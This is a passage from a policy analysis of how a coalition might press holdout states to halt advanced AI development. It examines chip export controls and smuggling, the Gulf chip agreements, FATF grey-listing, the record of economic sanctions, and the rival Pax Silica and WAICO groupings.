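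The same rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. It exempts shipments to qualifying companies with headquarters in the United States if the shipper reports them. Within weeks, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and banks put loans for related data centres on hold, according to Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*. A coalition that imposed such a restriction could make access conditional by telling a country such as Malaysia which safeguards would get the restriction lifted.

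### How much got through?

Smuggling is the main weakness in this record. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) made two separate estimates of how much computing capacity smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. One started from indictments and news reports of chips leaving legal supply chains, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by the volume each sold. Combined, the estimates gave a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of the compute in China, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling the authorities detect.

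Later evidence suggests that restricted chips kept reaching China. Nanos and colleagues say that Chinese buyers have obtained restricted Nvidia chips that together draw more than 1.5 gigawatts. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, that is around a million chips. Their analysis relies partly on customs records, in which China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does. Much of that gap does not reflect smuggling, because China records where a server was made while Taiwan records its first destination, and some of the servers contain no AI chips. But servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is typical only of AI servers.

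Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which was generally legal before the November rule. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. The two can be hard to tell apart, as in the case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and rented many of them to Chinese customers. In late 2025 Nvidia's auditors couldn't find about 50,000 of the chips, though the company later said it had located substantially all of them. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

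Surprisingly few AI chips have reached China legally. The H200 policy could allow China to buy just under a million chips, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). Grunewald thinks only about 40,000 had arrived by November. China was partly responsible. Forkast reported that Washington approved sales to ten large Chinese companies in May 2026, but the deals stalled while the companies waited for clearance from their own government. A coalition that offers chips would have a poor inducement for any government that would rather not depend on the seller.

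Even so, the controls have left China with far less compute than it could have bought. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's expected output, which is equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, performs about half as well as an H100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2022. On paper, Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as the Ascend 950, though it costs perhaps twice as much.

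Despite this large gap in computing, the best Chinese models are only some months behind the leading American ones. The controls may have slowed Chinese developers, but a coalition shouldn't expect a country's lag in AI to be proportional to its shortage of chips. The American record also doesn't show whether withholding chips can win a commitment, because Washington hasn't publicly offered to lift the controls in return for limits on Chinese AI.

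### Chips in return for conditions

The Gulf agreements are better evidence for conditional access. The United Arab Emirates wanted large numbers of American chips, but US officials worried that G42, the leading Emirati AI company, would pass technology to China. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 with both governments' support, and G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations.

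The United States and the Emirates made a broader agreement in May 2025. The Emirates would align their national security rules with American ones, protect American technology from diversion, and finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those built in the Emirates. In return, they could expect enough chips for one of the world's largest data centre campuses, and American companies would operate much of it. That November, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia still need licences, so Washington can hold back later shipments if it thinks they have broken the terms.

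Belfield had predicted that the Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent limits on their access to chips. They accepted the conditions anyway, so access to chips seems able to change the policy of a rich state that has no chip industry. But both countries also wanted American investment and military protection, so it's hard to say how much of the change was due to chips.

These conditions were also fairly easy to accept. G42 replaced its Chinese suppliers with better American ones, and none of the published terms limits how capable an AI system either country may build. An agreement to halt advanced AI, by contrast, would offer chips to a state that promised not to use them for the most ambitious kind of training. The chips would therefore be worth less to governments that want to do such training, whose promises matter most.

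A buyer also has to trust the supplier for as long as the agreement lasts. The United States changed its policy on China's access to chips repeatedly between 2022 and 2026, and dropped its only worldwide system of conditions on chip access within four months of introducing it. A coalition asking for decades of restraint would need to make a more stable offer, perhaps one that could be changed only if several supplier states agreed.

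### How quickly does the pressure decay?

Better algorithms let developers get the same capability from less computing, so a shortage of chips gradually matters less. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimate that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Scher and colleagues assumed threefold a year in the MIRI draft.

Take a capability that needs 10^26 operations today. After two years of sixfold gains, it needs 10^26 ÷ 36, or about 2.8 × 10^24. At MIRI's figure of 10^15 operations a second for each H100, these are the chips a developer would need to finish the training in 100 days:

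| Years from now | Operations needed (sixfold gains) | H100s needed (sixfold gains) | H100s needed (threefold gains) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 11,600 | 11,600 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1,900 | 3,900 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 320 | 1,300 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 54 | 430 |

Within two years at the faster rate, the training run would need less than half the computing that triggers the November 2026 rule. After a little under four years, 16 H100s would be enough, which is the largest cluster the MIRI draft would leave unsupervised. Even with today's algorithms, smuggled chips could support 57 such training runs at once, based on the median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents.

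The same arithmetic shows how much time denial buys. If a holdout has 1/R of the computing that a capability requires, and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, it has to wait

ln R / ln g years

A holdout with one twenty-fifth of the computing it needs, roughly the ratio of Huawei's output to Nvidia's, would wait 1.8 years if gains are sixfold a year and 2.9 years if they are threefold. A shortage ten times worse would add only 1.3 years at the faster rate.

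These numbers are rough. Efficiency gains measured on large training runs may not carry over fully to small ones, and a state with few chips can't run many experiments to find its own improvements, though it can copy what others publish.

One trend in the coalition's favour is that chips age. Epoch AI found that a leading chip typically drops out of frontier training 3.9 years after its release, and performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year. A holdout relying on old chips therefore needs more machines and pays more for electricity to do the same work, and it must also replace machines that fail.

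The other is that the frontier keeps advancing. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Suppose that training runs outside the holdout grow at that rate while its own stock of chips stays fixed, and that everyone gets the sixfold yearly gains in efficiency. After two years, the holdout can do the equivalent of 36 times as much training as before, but its rivals can do 225 times as much, so it has fallen behind by a further factor of about six.

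So withholding chips can keep a country behind its rivals without keeping it below any fixed level of capability. In a race, falling behind may be what matters. But if the coalition halts its own development, the holdout starts to catch up. The coalition then has to keep the holdout below the level it considers dangerous, and every improvement in algorithms brings the holdout closer to that level. This is a strong argument for the MIRI draft's ban on efficiency research. If the ban slowed efficiency gains to twofold a year, they would take 4.6 years to offset a 25-fold shortage, instead of 1.8.

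### Does denial create a rival supplier?

Critics argue that withholding chips pushes a holdout to build its own supply, after which the coalition has nothing left to withhold. China offers some evidence for this. Epoch AI found that after official Nvidia exports paused in 2025, Huawei became the country's largest source of AI computing power, at least on paper. Huawei's production nearly doubles in 2026, from 800,000 chips to 1.5 million. Its software is still much less mature than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, it had to return to Nvidia's, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. But Chinese developers with no alternative will find and help fix the software's faults, which they would have less reason to do if they could buy freely from Nvidia.

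Defenders of the controls reply that a motivated country still needs chipmaking machines and memory. Huawei's main shortage is of memory rather than processors. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, could make tens of millions of Ascend processor dies a year for Huawei if it devoted all its advanced capacity to them. But Chinese companies have relied on a stockpile of more than 10 million foreign memory stacks, bought before the December 2024 restrictions, and Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Smuggling in ten times its domestic memory supply that year, which is implausibly much, would raise that to only about 11%.

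Defenders also point out that selling the chips would give a rival the computing power immediately. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, studied possible sales to China of the B30A, a version of Nvidia's current generation of chips. It estimated that a cluster of B30As would cost only about 20% more than an equally powerful cluster of Nvidia's best chips. The sales could therefore have given Chinese laboratories supercomputers as powerful as American ones, while the United States would have gained the ability to threaten a cutoff later. Beijing was slow to approve purchases of Nvidia's H200, which suggests that it wanted its own chip industry whether or not it could buy American chips.

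The reply is convincing if the aim is to keep China behind the United States, but much less so if the aim is a halt. Epoch AI thinks Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory chips. That might be a small fraction of Nvidia's output by then, but it would be enough for more than a thousand simultaneous training runs of 10^26 operations. Huawei's 2026 output of 880,000 H100-equivalents would already be enough for about 75 such runs.

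Withholding chips therefore can't substitute for Chinese membership. It would put more pressure on a holdout with no chip factories, such as Brazil or Saudi Arabia, particularly if China had joined and also refused to sell. Such a state would have to smuggle chips or spend many years building its own industry. The coalition could use that time to negotiate, but it would probably have only a few years if algorithms keep improving at their present rate.

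## Do blacklists and sanctions change what holdouts do?

While a holdout is short of chips, the coalition could also pressure its finances and trade. The MIRI team proposes penalties including blacklisting, economic sanctions and visa bans. Penalties under the middle-power agreement would escalate from targeted sanctions to complete isolation. Governments have used such measures against money laundering and nuclear weapons for decades, so there is far more evidence about them than about bans on AI services or chips.

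### How the financial blacklist works

The G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to make it harder for criminals to move money through banks. It has about 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards, the 40 Recommendations. FATF's reviews resemble jurisdictional certification because it judges a country's laws and regulators instead of its individual banks.

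Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) describe the procedure in *Do Warnings Change Behavior*. About five experts visit the country for around ten working days, and at least 27 weeks then pass before the task force discusses their report. The experts grade the country on the 40 Recommendations, which mostly concern its laws, and on 11 outcomes, which concern results such as convictions. According to FATF's *High risk and other monitored jurisdictions*, any one of these results leads to a closer review:

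- poor grades on at least 20 recommendations
- poor grades on at least three of six core recommendations
- low or moderate effectiveness on at least nine outcomes, with at least two of them low
- low effectiveness on at least six outcomes

A country can also come under review if it won't publish its results promptly or if a member reports a specific threat. A country with poor grades normally gets a year to improve before the task force can name it publicly.

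In October 2024 the task force decided to concentrate on its own members, on high-income countries, and on countries with more than $10 billion in financial assets. It now spares the least developed countries unless they pose a significant risk, and can give them two years to improve instead of one. The task force expected these changes to halve the number of low-capacity countries on its lists (FATF 2024). An AI coalition could similarly review the countries with the most chips first.

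The task force updates two lists every February, June and October. Countries on the grey list have weak controls but have agreed to a plan for fixing them. Countries on the black list have serious weaknesses and have made too little progress. On 30 October 2026 the task force took Bulgaria, Ivory Coast, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco off the grey list and left Iran, North Korea and Myanmar on the black list, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). The task force asks all countries to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, such as restricting business with their banks, but asks only for extra checks on Myanmar.

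Grey-listing hurts a country through the reactions of foreign banks. The task force can't fine anyone, and a listing doesn't forbid any transaction. But a small country's banks usually can't make payments in dollars or euros on their own, so they hold accounts at large banks abroad, called correspondent banks. Suppose a correspondent earns $200,000 a year from one such client and spends $120,000 on checking its payments. If a listing doubles the cost of the checks, the correspondent loses $40,000 a year on the client and may close the account, even if the client is honest. Many banks also build the official lists into their compliance software, so their treatment of a country can change as soon as the task force publishes a decision.

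National laws can strengthen or weaken this effect. The European Union and Britain have used both the grey list and the black list in their own rules (Basel Institute on Governance, 2025). But since 30 June 2026, British law has required extra checks because of a customer's country only if that country is on the black list, according to HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026). Banks must still make them when they judge the risk to be high for other reasons. A coalition that published a list of AI holdouts would have to decide how its members' banks, cloud companies and insurers should treat the states on it.

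### How much does a listing hurt?

Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argued that banks and investors enforce the Financial Action Task Force's blacklist. Listed countries were more likely to pass laws against terrorist financing that met the task force's standard, especially if they relied heavily on international markets. Morse also found that cross-border bank lending to listed countries fell by around 15%.

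The best-known estimate of the wider damage comes from Kida and Paetzold (2021), two researchers at the International Monetary Fund. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, they studied 89 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. They used machine learning to choose which other influences, such as interest rates and growth, to control for. When a country was put on the grey list, its capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP, with declines in direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and bank lending.

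Lagarda and Verastegui, at the Inter-American Development Bank, estimated a much smaller drop. They studied 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the grey list, and found that inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. A country with an annual GDP of $40 billion, or about $10 billion a quarter, would lose $130 million to $260 million of inflows in a quarter by their estimate, compared with $760 million by the IMF researchers' estimate.

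Even the smaller effect is uncertain. Morse's lending result depended on only ten listed countries. With a much larger sample, the estimated fall in lending is about 2% and could easily be zero. Robert Kudrle's earlier study of 38 tax havens also found little effect. One likely reason is that big banks buy detailed information about individual customers, so a warning about a whole country adds little to what they know. Investors may also react before a listing. Kida and Paetzold found that money started leaving a few quarters before the announcement, which makes the effect of the listing itself harder to isolate.

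A listing therefore probably does moderate harm on average. Lagarda and Verastegui found the biggest declines in developing countries that were open to trade and foreign capital. But a government can't know how badly its country will suffer, and fear of a large loss can be enough to make it pass a law. A new AI coalition would find that fear harder to exploit because it would have no record of causing such losses.

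Countries that left the grey list recovered only 40% to 70% of the inflows they had lost, presumably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. A government that expects only a partial recovery has more reason to comply before it is listed, but less reason to comply afterward.

### Did listed countries change their practice?

By October 2024 the task force had reviewed 137 countries and territories and publicly listed 112 of them. SAMIFIN's *"Black and grey" lists* reproduces a tally showing that 85 of those had made the required reforms and left the process. That is a success rate of 76%, but the task force both set the requirements and judged whether they were met.

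Countries have found it much easier to change their laws than to improve their results. In a 2022 review of its own system, the task force found that countries' average compliance with the 40 Recommendations had risen from 36% in 2012 to 76%. But nearly all still had low or moderate grades for how well their banks and other businesses prevented money laundering.

For their book *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether firms that set up companies for clients follow the task force's rules, which require them to establish who those clients are. Posing as consultants, they sent thousands of emails to such firms in more than 180 countries. Almost half of the firms that replied didn't ask for proper identification, and mentioning the rules in the email made no clear difference. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich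 countries, possibly because years of international pressure on the havens, including earlier blacklists, had changed practice there.

Pakistan did more than pass laws while it was on the grey list, from June 2018 to October 2022. Its action plan grew to 34 items, some of which required it to prosecute leaders of armed groups it had long tolerated. In February 2020 a Pakistani court convicted Hafiz Saeed, whom India and the United States blame for the 2008 Mumbai attacks, of financing terrorism. Imprisoning him was a real change, even if Pakistan did only what it needed to get off the list.

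Listing doesn't always work this quickly. When the task force removed the four countries from its grey list in October 2026, it also warned Vietnam about slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*). An AI coalition would do better to ask a listed country for steps inspectors can check, such as closing a particular computing cluster, than for a law or a strategy.

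### How often do economic sanctions succeed?

Economic sanctions are a harsher penalty, because governments order companies to stop trading instead of leaving the decision to them. The standard collection of cases is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott. For each case, they scored from 1 to 4 how far the target did what the sanctioning governments wanted, and from 1 to 4 how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success. In the third edition (2007, with Barbara Oegg), 70 of 204 cases passed, or 34%:

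| Goal | Successes | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 22 | 43 | 51% |
| Regime change | 25 | 80 | 31% |
| Stopping a military adventure | 4 | 19 | 21% |
| Weakening a military | 9 | 29 | 31% |
| Other major policy change | 10 | 33 | 30% |

Robert Pape thought these numbers were far too high. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), he reexamined the 40 cases, out of 115, that an earlier edition had counted as successes. He accepted only five, which would make the success rate about 4%. He argued that military force had settled 18 of the 40, that the target never conceded in eight, that six were ordinary trade disputes, and that three were impossible to judge.

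Elliott replied that Pape had set too high a standard, since sanctions can help even when a government also uses force. Both positions make sense. A coalition willing to combine sanctions with other pressure could use Elliott's standard, but one that hoped to avoid force altogether should pay more attention to Pape's.

A newer collection, the Global Sanctions Data Base, covers 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023 (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2025). Using an earlier version, its researchers found that targets had at least partly met about half of the sanctions' stated goals and had completely met about 35% (The New York Times, 2022). Two of the researchers warned that such scoring is partly subjective. A target may also have changed its policy for some other reason.

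It is also unclear whether sanctions are becoming more successful. *The global sanctions data base*, by Felbermayr, Kirilakha and colleagues, found that the success rate rose until 1995 and then fell. *Reflections on the Impact of Economic Sanctions*, by Syropoulos and Yotov (2023), mentions evidence that the rate may be rising, but concludes that most sanctions still miss their goals.

For an AI coalition, the success rates of sanctions for different goals are more useful than the average, because some of its demands would be much larger than others. Asking a country with no advanced AI industry to register its chips is a modest policy change, while asking a leading AI power to give up superintelligence is closer to asking it to abandon a military programme.

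### Why threats do better than sanctions

All these success rates leave out countries that gave in before anyone sanctioned them. Daniel Drezner's study of American cases, *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003), found that disputes that ended at the threat stage brought larger concessions than those that went on to sanctions. The New York Times describes another database, covering threats and sanctions up to 2005, in which the overall success rate is also higher when threats are included.

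This selection effect makes sanctions look less effective than they are, because the countries that give in most easily never become sanctions cases. In the studies of environmental treaties, selection could have the opposite effect and make trade bans look more effective than they were.

Suppose a coalition threatens 100 countries with sanctions, and 60 of them would lose more from being sanctioned than from conceding. Fifty of the 60 believe the threat and concede. The other ten think it is a bluff and concede only after they are sanctioned. The remaining 40 never concede. The coalition has sanctioned 50 countries and ten of them have conceded, a success rate of 20%. Including the countries that conceded before being sanctioned, the policy has worked on 60 of the 100.

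The example also shows why a coalition might keep up sanctions that are failing. If it stopped sanctioning the 40 stubborn countries, the next country it threatened would be more likely to think the coalition was bluffing.

Threats may be less effective than they look, because governments choose whom to threaten and may pick countries they expect to give in. And in a halt on superintelligence, the countries that refuse to give in are the most dangerous ones.

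### Who was deterred from building nuclear weapons?

Between 1976 and 1978 the US Congress passed laws that cut off aid or nuclear exports to countries that pursued certain weapons-related technologies. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller found that sanctions since then had generally failed to stop nuclear programmes already under way, but that countries that depended on the United States for trade, aid or protection became less likely to start one.

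The countries that went ahead anyway, such as North Korea, Iran and Syria, had little to lose from American sanctions. They are also the best-known sanctions cases, which makes the policy look like a failure.

South Korea shows how the threat of sanctions could work on a dependent country. In the 1970s it planned to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium, which can be used in bombs. The United States threatened to withhold financing for a nuclear power reactor and raised doubts about the wider alliance, and South Korea cancelled the purchase in early 1976. Taiwan made similar concessions the following year but continued some secret nuclear work until 1988.

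It is difficult to prove that sanctions deterred any country from seeking nuclear weapons, because countries that depend on the United States often have American military protection too, and so have less need for a bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the end of the Cold War also reduced demand for nuclear weapons. But Miller's argument explains the timing quite well, since nuclear ambitions became rarer among dependent countries after the American threat of sanctions became credible.

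Pakistan's case shows how easily a threat of sanctions can lose credibility. The United States cut off aid in 1979 over Pakistan's nuclear programme, but resumed it two years later because it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. It cut aid again in 1990, after the Soviet withdrawal. When India and then Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, the United States imposed new sanctions on both. It lifted most of them in 2001, when it wanted the two countries' help after the September 11 attacks.

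Pakistan was poor and depended on aid, yet it accepted years of sanctions to get a nuclear bomb. Two decades later, it jailed the militant leader Hafiz Saeed to get off the Financial Action Task Force's grey list. It complied the second time mainly because it had to give up much less.

### Are North Korea and Iran good examples?

The world has treated North Korea and Iran, the MIRI team's examples of how holdouts are handled, much more harshly than it usually treats countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iran is still a party to the treaty, and North Korea was one until 2003. Among the countries that never signed, India and Pakistan faced sanctions for only a few years after their 1998 tests, and Israel has received billions of dollars in American military aid.

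| Date | North Korea | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty | International inspectors investigate its secret nuclear work |
| 2006 | First nuclear test, in October, then UN sanctions | First UN sanctions, in December |
| 2010–2012 | Continues building weapons | Tougher UN, American and European sanctions |
| 2015 | Continues building weapons | Accepts limits in return for relief from sanctions |
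| 2017 | Sixth nuclear test, and bans on most of its exports | Keeps to the limits |
| 2018 | Offers talks on its weapons | The United States leaves the agreement and restores its sanctions |
| 2025 | Has about 50 warheads, by one common estimate | Israel and the United States bomb its nuclear sites, and UN sanctions return |

The sanctions on North Korea are the more obvious failure. The UN Security Council banned the country's exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles in 2017, and its total exports fell by more than 80% the next year. In February 2019 Kim Jong Un offered to close the country's main nuclear complex if the United States supported lifting the most damaging sanctions. His offer suggests the sanctions hurt, but the talks collapsed and North Korea kept its weapons. China remained its main trading partner throughout. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored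 the sanctions.

Iran is a more encouraging case. Its oil exports fell by roughly half after the American and European sanctions of 2012. Under the 2015 agreement, it cut its stock of enriched uranium by about 98% and accepted close inspections. Sanctions were probably a large part of the reason, though Iran also got to keep a limited enrichment programme that the United States had previously opposed. The United States then withdrew and restored sanctions while Iran was still complying, which gave Iran little reason to keep its side of the agreement. Iran gradually broke the limits, and by June 2025 it had more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade.

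Sanctions on these two countries plausibly also deterred others from seeking nuclear weapons, as defenders of MIRI's comparison can argue, and Miller's evidence supports this. A government that looks at North Korea's poverty has good reason not to follow its example. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today only nine do. But proliferation was already slower than Kennedy feared before either country faced UN sanctions, so deterrence from those sanctions can explain only part of the difference.

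The reply is also weaker for superintelligence than for nuclear weapons. The world has lived with a nuclear-armed North Korea for 20 years, but if MIRI is right, the world might not survive if even one holdout built superintelligence.

Sanctions may also be too slow. More than eight years passed between the first UN sanctions on Iran and the 2015 agreement. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb less than four years after leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. With better algorithms, an AI holdout might need only a few years to make up for a shortage of chips. An AI coalition would therefore have to agree on its sanctions before it needed them, so that a government could see the full penalties before starting a forbidden project.

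### Visa bans and secondary sanctions

Governments increasingly use travel bans, often while also freezing bank accounts. A ban is easy to impose and punishes officials instead of the whole population, but a leader who expects to control a superintelligence is unlikely to give it up to be able to travel abroad. Banning a holdout's researchers could even backfire by keeping them at home, when the coalition would usually want them to leave and work somewhere safer. The coalition would do better to ban the officials and executives who run a forbidden project and offer visas to the engineers.

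Secondary sanctions, which punish companies in other countries for doing business with the target, are much more powerful. *Identifying the Effects of Sanctions on the Iranian Economy using Newspaper Coverage* (2021) lists American secondary sanctions on Iran from 2006, and sanctions on banks that dealt with Iran's central bank from the end of 2011. Foreign banks then had to choose between Iran and the American financial system, and for most of them access to the American system clearly mattered more.

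The sanctions that the United States restored on Iran in 2018 affected companies even in countries that opposed them. European governments had objected to the American withdrawal from the Iran agreement, and the European Union forbade its companies to comply with the sanctions. The French oil company Total left a large Iranian gas project anyway. Britain, France and Germany set up a payment company, INSTEX, to keep some trade going, but it completed only one known transaction before they closed it in 2023.

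An AI coalition could use the same method against cloud companies, chip dealers and banks that served a forbidden project. It would work best if the United States took part, because few companies can do without dollars. It would also anger friendly governments, and it wouldn't reach companies with no business in the coalition. For example, small Chinese refineries with little exposure to American banks kept buying Iranian oil.

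### Which states would give in?

A threat should deter a government if the likely damage is greater than what it hopes to gain. If a country would lose $20 billion from sanctions but sees only a 50% chance that the coalition will impose them, the threat can outweigh a project worth up to $10 billion to it. The evidence points to different results for three kinds of state:

| Evidence | Small state that depends on trade | Middle power with many chips | Superpower |
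|---|---|---|---|
| Listings hurt open developing economies most | It would probably pass the laws, but might not enforce them | It would care if it wanted to be a financial centre | Other members might never agree to list it |
| Modest demands succeed more often | It has little advanced AI to give up | The demand is large if it plans to train leading models | The demand could hardly be larger |
| Threats work best before a programme starts | A threat would probably be enough | The coalition would need to act early | Its programmes already exist |
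| Secondary sanctions drive foreign companies away | Its banks and suppliers would leave quickly | Foreign cloud companies might leave, but its chips would stay | It could punish the same companies for leaving |

Small states are the easiest to persuade, and punishing them heavily might do more harm than good. If a small state's banks lost their accounts at foreign banks, ordinary people could find it harder to receive money from relatives abroad. The Financial Action Task Force decided to treat the poorest countries more leniently, partly for such reasons.

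The United Arab Emirates gives some idea of how a middle power might respond. While it was on the grey list, from March 2022 to February 2024, it increased fines and prosecutions for money laundering. Dubai's business as a financial centre gave the country a strong reason to cooperate, and better policing of banks didn't threaten its ambitions, though a halt on superintelligence might. India and Pakistan both decided that a strategic weapon was worth a period of sanctions, and both guessed correctly that the sanctions wouldn't last. A middle power with valuable chips, oil or military bases could make the same guess about an AI coalition's sanctions.

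Russia is the closest available case to a superpower, though its economy is much smaller than that of the United States or China. The Financial Action Task Force suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 but has not blacklisted it, despite repeated requests from Ukraine. Yalcin and colleagues found that the sanctions of 2022 and 2023 reduced Russia's trade with the countries that imposed them by about 24%, relative to its trade with other countries. Meanwhile, trading with China, India and Turkey became cheaper and easier. Yalcin and colleagues think this could have offset Russia's losses, and might even have left it better off overall.

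Sanctions didn't make Russia withdraw from Ukraine, and the United States and China each have far more trading partners and more ways to retaliate than Russia does. A coalition that included one of them could do considerable harm to the other's economy if it stayed out, but the record of sanctions gives little reason to expect that economic harm alone would make it stop.

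## What happens when rival coalitions compete for members?

The MIRI draft and the middle-power agreement both assume that a state faces a single coalition, so that refusing to join means going without what that coalition offers. That was no longer a safe assumption in 2026. The United States and China each gathered a group of states around its own AI plans, and Kazakhstan joined both. The growth of these groups gives some idea of how governments bargain when both superpowers want them as members. It doesn't show how many states would accept limits on dangerous AI, because neither group exists to impose them.

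### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains for AI models, chips and critical minerals. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its declaration at the start, and it had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). Ten of them, including the European Union, Germany, the Netherlands and Kazakhstan, joined around the time of a summit in Washington in June. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

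Belfield considers five states essential for withholding AI chips, and all of them except Taiwan have signed the declaration. A group with these members could put severe pressure on outsiders if it wanted to.

Pax Silica has so far asked very little even of its members. The *Pax Silica Declaration* is non-binding. Its signatories say they will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. They also intend to act together against dumping and overcapacity, and to cooperate in enforcing their own rules on sensitive technologies. They recognise that "trustworthy systems" are essential to their security and prosperity, but the word "safety" doesn't appear, and none of them promises to test, report or limit anything.

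In return, members get access to shared AI investment opportunities, according to *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026). The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) mentions new openings for European business. In July the State Department also offered some public money, inviting bids for three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each. The plan is to build a platform that records where chips, AI equipment and minerals come from and speeds them through customs, starting with a pilot in Panama. An agreement to limit AI could use a similar platform for the chip registry in Belfield's plan.

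Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* lists the usual criticisms of the initiative: it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

At the June summit, the United States and 34 others also signed a looser text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, usually called the AI Opportunity Statement. The signatories support "pro-innovation regulation", plan joint research on energy and minerals, want to expand access to compute, and say they will explore exporting their AI technology together. The statement wouldn't legally prevent a government that signed it from later agreeing to a ceiling on training runs, but doing so would be awkward.

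### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. They included Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, and The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela. Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed two weeks later (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)), bringing the total to at least 37.

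WAICO is an intergovernmental organisation based on a treaty, unlike Pax Silica. Safety is among its stated aims. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes its purpose as the orderly development of AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Its main functions are more technical. It will harmonise standards, help AI systems work together and support open-source software, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a group of post-Soviet communications authorities.

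Kazakhstan's government published the draft agreement for comment before signing it. Elgeldina reported in *Kazakhstan May Become Founding Member of New International AI Organization* that, under the draft, members would cooperate on AI governance, standards and safe development "for civilian purposes only". The published summaries mention no cap on training, no inspections and no penalty for a member that builds something dangerous. The civilian limit would also leave out military projects, a gap shared by Trager and colleagues' certification plan.

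WAICO members get a forum for exchanging expertise and a say in the organisation's standards. China has separately promised 5,000 places in AI training programmes over five years to developing countries in general, so a state apparently doesn't need to join WAICO to benefit. Even if China reserved every place for the other 36 signatories, each would get about 28 a year.

### Washington's draft ultimatum

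Kazakh minister Zhaslan Madiyev signed both the Pax Silica declaration in Washington and the WAICO agreement in Shanghai, three weeks apart. On 14 August, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter telling the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement to choose between the rival coalitions.

The officials wrote that a country could not combine its commitment to the Pax Silica declaration with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own", because "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". They didn't mention China by name. An American official quoted in Stanciuc's *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (2026) found it hard to see how a country could be a trusted partner in one technology ecosystem while signing up to a competing Chinese vision. The tone had been different when the State Department launched Pax Silica and described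 it as "not about isolating others", in a statement carried by LatestLY.

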